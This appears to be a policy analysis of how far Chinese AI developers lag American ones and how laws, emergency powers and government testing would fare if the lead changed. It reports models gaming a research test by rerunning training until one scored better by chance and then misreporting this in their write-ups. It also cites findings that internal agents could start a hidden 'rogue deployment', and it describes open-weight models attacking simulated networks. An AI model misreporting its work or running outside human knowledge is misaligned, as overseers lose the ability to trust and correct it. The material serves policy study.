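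But private questions may not account for the whole change. The physicist Stephen Hsu, quoted by Pearl, thinks American models are stronger in maths and science, which the Chinese developers he talks to have not prioritised. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives science 25 percent of the index, up from 20 percent in September. A Chinese developer could therefore fall behind on the new version even if it had never practised on the old questions.

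A 12-point gap also doesn't mean that Chinese developers are years behind. Raschka's figure of a 93-day lag is for the same model, five weeks later. American models have been improving so fast that three months of progress makes a large difference on a hard test.

### Two months or eight for the same model

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind American models depend heavily on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, gives a similar lag of 2.2 months. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

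CAISI and DeepSeek largely agree about how well DeepSeek V4 Pro does mathematics. It scored 97 percent on one set of competition problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 percent. But on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.6 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

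CAISI combines its tests on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are better by a factor of

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5.

On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI is a US government body and might prefer to find a large American lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead over DeepSeek's model is therefore the better one for a crisis planner, though that estimate is now seven months old.

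Models that the public can't use also affect the figures. In June, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points but was unavailable, and the best available model had 56. The best open-weight models had 44, so the gap was 16 points with Claude Fable 5 included and 12 without it.

On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, less than six weeks before K3 appeared, so Moonshot would have had to work quickly. If a follower depends on distillation, it can't close the gap completely, because it has to wait for access to each new model and then train on the outputs. It could stay only a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

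### Seven times the chips

American companies have about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent. It may seem strange that a country with a seventh of the chips is only months behind, but the frontier moves quickly enough to explain it. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, Chinese developers with the same methods and growth rate but a seventh of the compute would be behind by

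log 7 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.89 years,

or between ten and eleven months. Measured lags are mostly shorter than this, which suggests that Chinese developers make up some of the difference in other ways.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and it scored almost as well, 148 against 150 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. If efficiency triples each year, matching GPT-5 by then would still have taken about 60 percent of the original compute, far more than the 9 percent Epoch estimates Moonshot used.

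Distillation, good engineering or training for tests could account for the rest. Epoch AI also labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. American companies differ greatly in how well their models perform relative to the compute they use. Grok 4 scored slightly lower than Moonshot's K2.5, although xAI used more than 80 times as much compute for it, by another speculative estimate.

National totals also cover far more than training, and even a popular model can be cheap to serve. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, which connects developers to many companies' models. Dax Raad, a software entrepreneur quoted by VnExpress, estimated that one rack of Nvidia servers, costing $6 million to $7 million, could have handled nearly all of OpenRouter's DeepSeek traffic on October 27.

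The 10 percent figure could understate what Chinese developers can use, because it counts chips by ownership and they also rent some abroad. It could also overstate what they can use. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese AI chips often run on incompatible software, so developers lose time adapting their models.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says the leading American companies are betting that better hardware will produce transformative AI. They could still be right, because compute would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. Once AI can do AI research, a country with seven times the chips can run about seven times as many automated researchers of the same quality. A follower that is three months behind today could then quickly fall further behind, so the American advantage would probably be larger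 than the current lag in the kind of crisis many planners fear most.

### DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

Three Chinese releases surprised people who thought they knew how far ahead the United States was. The first was DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1.

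Investors were probably more surprised than they should have been. R1 fitted existing trends, and by Raschka's measure it was more than four months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was still behind the leading American models, but noted that more and more Chinese companies were reaching their country's frontier.

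Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents. On the Artificial Analysis index, it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. In July, Kimi K3 came third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A month earlier, the best open-weight models had been 12 points behind the best available American model.

K3 had fallen from near the top to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, described the gap between the two countries' models as "narrow and fragile". K3.1 Pro also fell from near the top to ninth in October, but this time because the tests had changed.

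The leading Chinese company has also changed. By Epoch AI's scores, it was Alibaba in July 2025, DeepSeek in December, Moonshot in January 2026, and Z.ai in early April, before Moonshot regained the lead two weeks later. On Arena in March, ByteDance had the top Chinese model. An American official who had spent 2025 building contacts at DeepSeek would have had the wrong contacts for both of the surprises in the summer of 2026.

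### How the forecasts turned out

In April 2024 Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said Chinese developers were perhaps two years behind. A month later Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the American lead at two or three years. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model four months after its September 2024 release, whereas a two-year lag would have delayed a Chinese match until the autumn of 2026.

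Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, still says that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two to three years, and that it has been two to three months since. Epoch AI's measured gap has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. The experts may have been considering chips and original research as well as test results, but anyone who used their estimates to plan a pause would have greatly overestimated the time available.

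Aschenbrenner warned in the same year that the United States was about to lose its lead through poor security, but this has not happened on any broad public measure. Later forecasts of when China would catch up also tended to be too early. In October 2025, the annual State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese developer would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard within a year. The report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explained that the result should cover broad capability, not just a narrow category, and survive routine updates.

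A year later, the State of AI Report marked the prediction correct because Kimi K3 had ranked first on Arena's web development leaderboard in July. The report acknowledged that Kimi K3 did not lead overall. The prediction was wrong by the stricter standard the report had set earlier.

Extending a trend line worked poorly too. Around June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero around December 3. Raschka measured the lag on that day, using a different index from the same firm, and got 93 days.

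Dborin had not taken the trend line seriously. The average lag across 18 tests stayed just under five months for the whole period, so the forecast of little change was more accurate than the more dramatic one. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most other tests grew.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that such trends mislead because the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new approach, such as training models to reason, and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to catch up with an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Three eras are very few to draw a pattern from. But if the gap does move in cycles, a planner who measures it late in a cycle will underestimate the next jump.

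Recent forecasts still disagree about whether the American lead will grow or shrink. In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst questioned how long the United States could keep its lead. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

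Governments have misjudged a rival's progress before. In July 1949, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. The CIA repeated its estimate on September 20, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it. Spies had given Soviet scientists the American design, which saved them time, as distillation or stolen methods might for an AI developer now. Today's planners can test Chinese models as soon as they come out, but they could make the same mistake about a secret state project.

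### Which company came first

The table shows who had the highest overall score at various dates. The scores come from Epoch AI's index until April 2026 and from Artificial Analysis after that.

| Date | First place | Model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 |
| July 2025 | xAI and OpenAI, almost level | Grok 4 and o3 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
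| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
| February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, level | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| October 28, 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| December 3, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Every company in the table is American. Stanford's AI Index, however, says that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. But its example from February 2025, according to Business Today (2026), is that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system. On Epoch AI's broader index, no Chinese model has led at any point since 2023.

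The table makes the turnover look somewhat worse than it was, because many of its dates are ones when the lead changed. Someone who predicted in December 2025 that OpenAI would still be first in June would have been wrong, but the same prediction about Anthropic from June to December would have been right, although Anthropic shared the lead and lost it in between. Some of the margins were tiny. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had not yet released, passed Claude Opus 5.5 by one point.

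Which company leads can also depend on the test. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was first on Arena, while Epoch AI's scores put it behind models from OpenAI and Google. By then, insiders already thought Anthropic was ahead in coding agents, months before it led the overall index. For a planner concerned about automated AI research, the insiders' judgment was probably a better guide than the overall score.

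So far, it has been much safer to assume that the leading AI company will be American than to assume it will be a particular company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But the record covers less than four years and only models that outsiders could test. To learn how far to trust their own judgment, officials could write down every three months which company they expect to lead in six months and how far behind they expect China to be, then compare their forecasts with what happened.

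## Does the critical moment come at the leader or at a follower?

Predicting which company or country will lead is useful only if the crisis starts with the leader. It might, because a developer that uses AI to do much of its research could pull far ahead. But dangerous abilities also spread, so an attack that only a closely guarded American model can carry out in spring may be possible by autumn with a model that anyone can download.

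### How three months become a year

Suppose a company reaches the level at which its own AI makes research four times as fast, and its nearest competitor is three months behind. By the time the competitor reaches the same level, the leader has made

3 × 4 = 12 months

of progress at the old pace. The competitor then works four times as fast too, so the gap stays at 12 ordinary months until the leader speeds up again. If those 12 months of progress doubled the leader's speed-up to eightfold, the gap would grow to 24 ordinary months by the time the competitor caught up with that level as well.

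The competitor is never more than three months behind, so the leader can't pause for longer than before without losing its lead. But the leader could do more and more before anyone could respond, such as finding flaws in everyone else's software. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that this advantage gives companies a strong incentive to remove people from the research process.

Several things could shrink the gap.

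| Situation | Gap when the competitor reaches the threshold, in ordinary months |
|---|---|
| Nothing slows the leader or helps the competitor | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Distillation lets the competitor arrive after two months | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Waiting for experiments holds the speed-up to 1.8 | 3 × 1.8 ≈ 5.5 |
| The competitor steals the leader's newest model and methods | 0 at first |

The third row allows for a shortage of compute. Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half of their work ten times as fast. A ten-month project then takes 5.5 months, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI researchers would at most double the pace unless they needed fewer experiments or got more chips.

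A competitor can distill only models it can use. A leader could prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it in-house, but would lose the income from selling it. A competitor could still steal the model, and would get the research speed-up immediately. But a Chinese developer with far fewer chips than its American rival could run fewer copies of a stolen model, so it would probably start to fall behind again.

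### Can AI do AI research yet?

The fourfold speed-up is an assumption. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for the real figure, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

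At double speed, a three-month lead would equal six months at ordinary speed. But METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't do much to settle this.

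Even if Anthropic works faster, its lead doesn't necessarily grow. Competitors have coding agents too, and can often buy Anthropic's. The leader pulls further ahead only to the extent that the AI it uses for its own research is better than theirs.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that gives an idea of how much a better model might speed up research. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. If this held for all AI research, a company with a four-month lead could work nearly twice as fast as one that had only the older model. It probably doesn't, because a lot of research lacks the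 clear measure of success that this task had.

AI does much worse when it has to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a new way to train models. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

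Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15 percent to account for this, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Sol left this out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing.

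Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training but still couldn't match it. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed at others. But the misleading write-ups are a problem for any company hoping to remove people from research, because somebody has to check the results.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome from two case studies. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

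OpenAI's figures are also mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs its models. The evidence as a whole suggests that AI is already speeding up research by doing much of the engineering, while people still supply most of the good ideas. The leader's advantage may therefore be growing, but much more slowly than in the fourfold example.

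Forecasts of when this will change differ widely:

- A simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
- Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.
- FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for automated research by late 2027 at roughly 30 percent.
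- *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, expects AI to match people at months-long research projects in under a decade if trends continue.

These forecasts concern different events, so they disagree less than they appear to. An automated researcher as good as a junior employee could fulfill Altman's forecast without starting an intelligence explosion. Still, a crisis planner can't assume that the leader will or won't pull ahead rapidly in 2027.

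### The same ability without the guards

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights, and users can then remove the model's built-in safeguards. A crisis could therefore start with a follower's model whose weights are public, even if the leader's model had the same ability months earlier and the leader kept it under control.

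In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattack capability. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

The two ends of the newer range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But a long attack without human help is closer to what crisis planners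 fear, so the seven-month figure may be more useful to them.

The models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

### Three or four months to prepare

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. One of its test networks, The Last Ones, shows how short this time can be. The network simulates a company with about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

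If an open-weight model had followed four to seven months later, it would have completed the attack between August and November. With the older lag of six to ten months, defenders would have had until at least October.

Kimi K3 completed the attack sooner, succeeding in one of ten attempts when UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by July 27, which was 117 days after April 1 and 88 days after April 30. That schedule gave defenders about three to four months before anyone could download a model that sometimes completed the attack.

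K3 was still much less reliable than the best closed models, which succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent.

The test network had a planted way in and no defenders, whereas a real company's security team might notice failed attempts. K3 was therefore a threat to small, poorly defended organisations sooner than to well-protected ones.

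On a harder test of exploiting known software flaws, K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 76 percent for the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Moonshot distilled the public version of Fable 5, as Kratsios said, K3 would have learned less about hacking than about other subjects, because Anthropic's filters sent cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. The leader's safeguards may therefore have slowed the follower as well as the leader's own users.

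The lag doesn't seem to have kept shrinking. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the lag grew. But open-weight models still become more dangerous if they stay a fixed time behind a fast-improving leader. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 had successfully attacked several versions of a widely used web browser by itself in a controlled test.

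A follower can also choose to make its model less dangerous. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before publishing its weights. This should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because anyone who wanted the missing ability would have to train it into the model. It could also make K3.1 Pro lag further behind in cybersecurity than in other subjects. But nothing obliges Moonshot to do the same with its next model, and Z.ai has been making its models better at cyber tasks.

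Open-weight models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agent, and Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, while defenders such as hospitals can't adapt that fast.

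Some supporters of open models are less confident than they were. Lambert (2026) reconsidered the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October. Lambert expects the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. If so, three or four months is enough to fix the most important software, but not to install the fixes at every hospital and small business that uses it.

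### Which crises depend most on the leader

Of the crises considered here, an attempt to seize power depends most on who leads. Someone who wants to overpower a government needs AI that the government and its allies can't match, and a growing lead would provide it. The leader's identity also determines which courts, boards or officials could intervene. A follower's model might still be enough for a ruler to tighten control at home if nobody else in the country had anything comparable.

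Loss of control depends on an AI's capability rather than its developer's rank, so it could begin at a follower. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. This can happen before a company releases anything, so the developer may be the only one able to notice it.

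Suppose a careful leader has a 2 percent chance of losing control of a model at some dangerous level, and three less careful followers each have a 5 percent chance when they reach it. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95³ ≈ 16 percent.

A plan that removed all the risk at the leader would still leave a total risk of about 14 percent. Such a plan would be more valuable if the leader were a year of ordinary progress ahead, because the leader's AI might be able to contain a follower's weaker rogue model, while nobody else could contain the leader's. The faster AI automates research, the more a plan for loss of control should therefore focus on the leader.

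Cyber misuse depends less on the leader than on the most capable model attackers can use without effective safeguards. The leader still determines when defenders are warned and which of them can use its model to prepare. Defenders get no warning if the leader publishes the model's weights immediately or a thief leaks them. State cyberattacks depend more on who is ahead than criminal ones do, because a leading government could attack with a model it had never released.

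Biological misuse is similar, because criminals or terrorists could also use a model downloaded from a follower. The lag AISI found in cyber abilities doesn't show how much warning there would be, since AISI tested only those abilities and cautions against drawing conclusions about others. Defenders would also need more time, because a software company can issue a fix within days, while developing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine takes many months. A four-month warning might be enough to protect a bank's computers but far too short to prepare for a new pathogen.

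## Would laws, access and working relationships carry over to a new leader?

When a crisis begins, a government has to rely on its existing laws, testing arrangements and contacts. American officials have built most of theirs around a few American companies. This matters much more if the lead passes from OpenAI to Moonshot, a Chinese company, than if it passes to Google.

### What the safety laws cover

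California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that also earn more than $500 million a year have the heaviest duties. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties |
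|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
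| EU AI Act | Suppliers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay |

These laws apply in the same way whichever big American company leads. If Google overtook OpenAI, it would already have the same duties, and nobody would need to negotiate them.

The laws are less reliable if the new leader is small or trains its models with less compute. A small company with a very large model would have to report incidents to California but wouldn't need to publish a framework. A company that used less compute might have no duties. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is about a seventeenth of California's threshold and also below the European one. Moonshot's later models may have used more. The European Commission can designate a model below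 the European threshold as a systemic risk, and California reviews its definitions every year. But a developer with more efficient training might take the lead before either government acted.

SB 53 doesn't mention nationality, so it could legally apply to a Chinese developer, but California would struggle to find out about an incident in Hangzhou or to collect a fine of up to $1 million from a company with no American assets. The European Commission has more influence over a company that wants European customers, because it can fine suppliers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and require them to withdraw a model. But a company's duties under EU law start when it puts a model on the European market, so a Chinese company could use a dangerous model in-house for months without having to report anything. None of the four laws can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

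Even an American leader could comply with SB 53 and still report an incident too late. Unless people are in imminent danger, the law allows 15 days to report, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13. The state laws may also face federal opposition. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Department of Justice has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a different kind of AI law, Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination.

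### Emergency powers

Since Congress hasn't passed the AI Kill Switch Act, a president who wanted to stop a model would have to rely on older laws. One is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct American industry for national defence. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make companies report large training runs. The 1950 act would apply to any developer operating in the United States.

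The International Emergency Economic Powers Act reaches further abroad, because it lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. But it exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok's lawyers block a ban in 2020. Anyone distributing a Chinese open-weight model would probably make the same argument. They might also cite the First Amendment, since Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether model weights count as speech.

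The best test so far of an emergency power over a leading model is the June directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government didn't publish it, but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out its legal basis. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law and on its power to require a licence when military intelligence services in countries such as China might obtain an American product. Public reports said another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards.

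Anthropic had to get a licence before giving any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

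The directive shows that the US government can take a leading American model offline worldwide very quickly, but its legal basis is uncertain. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests the department may have lacked this power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

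Such a directive, like a shutdown order, wouldn't work on a closed Chinese model or on weights that people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

An order that affects only American developers could also change who is ahead. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the June restrictions might benefit Chinese rivals. An 18-day stop would only slightly reduce a lead measured in months, but if a president kept the leading American models offline for half a year, the most capable model in use might be one that no American order could restrict.

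### What government testers can see

CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from across the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

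Every company that has held or shared first place since 2023 has one of these agreements, so CAISI would probably keep its access if the lead passed between them again. But Meta and Amazon were not among the five signatories, and Amazon now has the best American open-weight model.

The government's early access under the executive order of June 2 is also voluntary. Officials use classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models it covers, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee. Pillsbury points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, so a new leader could refuse to take part.

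The UK AI Security Institute also relies on companies giving it access voluntarily, and has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain has even more reason to worry about losing this access, because it depends on foreign companies.

Neither institute needs permission to test a Chinese open-weight model. Testers can run it on their own computers, where Moonshot can't see their questions. They can examine its internal workings, retrain it so that it stops refusing requests, and test exactly the same model again a year later. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from a Z.ai model costs only a few thousand dollars in compute.

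If Moonshot kept the model closed, the testers would have to use its public service like any other customer. Moonshot could read their questions, block their accounts or change the model between tests. If the model did badly on a hacking test, the testers might not be able to tell whether it lacked the ability or was holding back. They couldn't test a model at all if Moonshot used it only in-house.

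Testers who rely on open weights get them on the same day as attackers. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service for about two weeks before publishing the weights, which gave testers a short head start, but they could only test the model with its safeguards on. If Beijing kept the most advanced models for domestic use, American officials could also lose their best view of Chinese progress just as a Chinese model took the lead.

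### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also lose its working relationship with a company that is still in the lead. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A planner could reasonably have expected the two to work closely together in a crisis a year later.

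Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, directed it to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion:

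- February 24: Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms.
- February 26: Anthropic refused.
- March 3: Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk".
- March 6: the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by September 2.

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company went to two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin wrote that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

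On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, didn't think a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions was the kind of risk the law meant (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

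The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

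Anthropic lost the Pentagon's trust without falling behind. It released Fable 5.1, which shared first place, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products. Amodei can still phone officials in a crisis despite the designation, but they also have to believe him. The Pentagon has already argued in court that Anthropic might tamper with a model, so it might not accept his assurance that one was under control.

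However, other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. CAISI still had its testing agreement in May, and in late June, while the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude, the Commerce Department approved Mythos 5 for American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A crisis plan that relied on the Commerce Department would have fared better than one that relied on the Pentagon. The dispute is a single case and concerned a contract rather than an emergency, but it suggests that planners need contacts between several agencies and each leading company.

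### Chinese open-weight models since July

American officials have few working relationships with Chinese developers. Their policy has focused on Chinese models that reach the United States. After Kimi K3 came out in July, the administration showed signs that it might ban advanced Chinese models, according to an Axios report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, found uncertainty in Washington about whether to restrict Chinese models at home and how tightly to control access to American ones.

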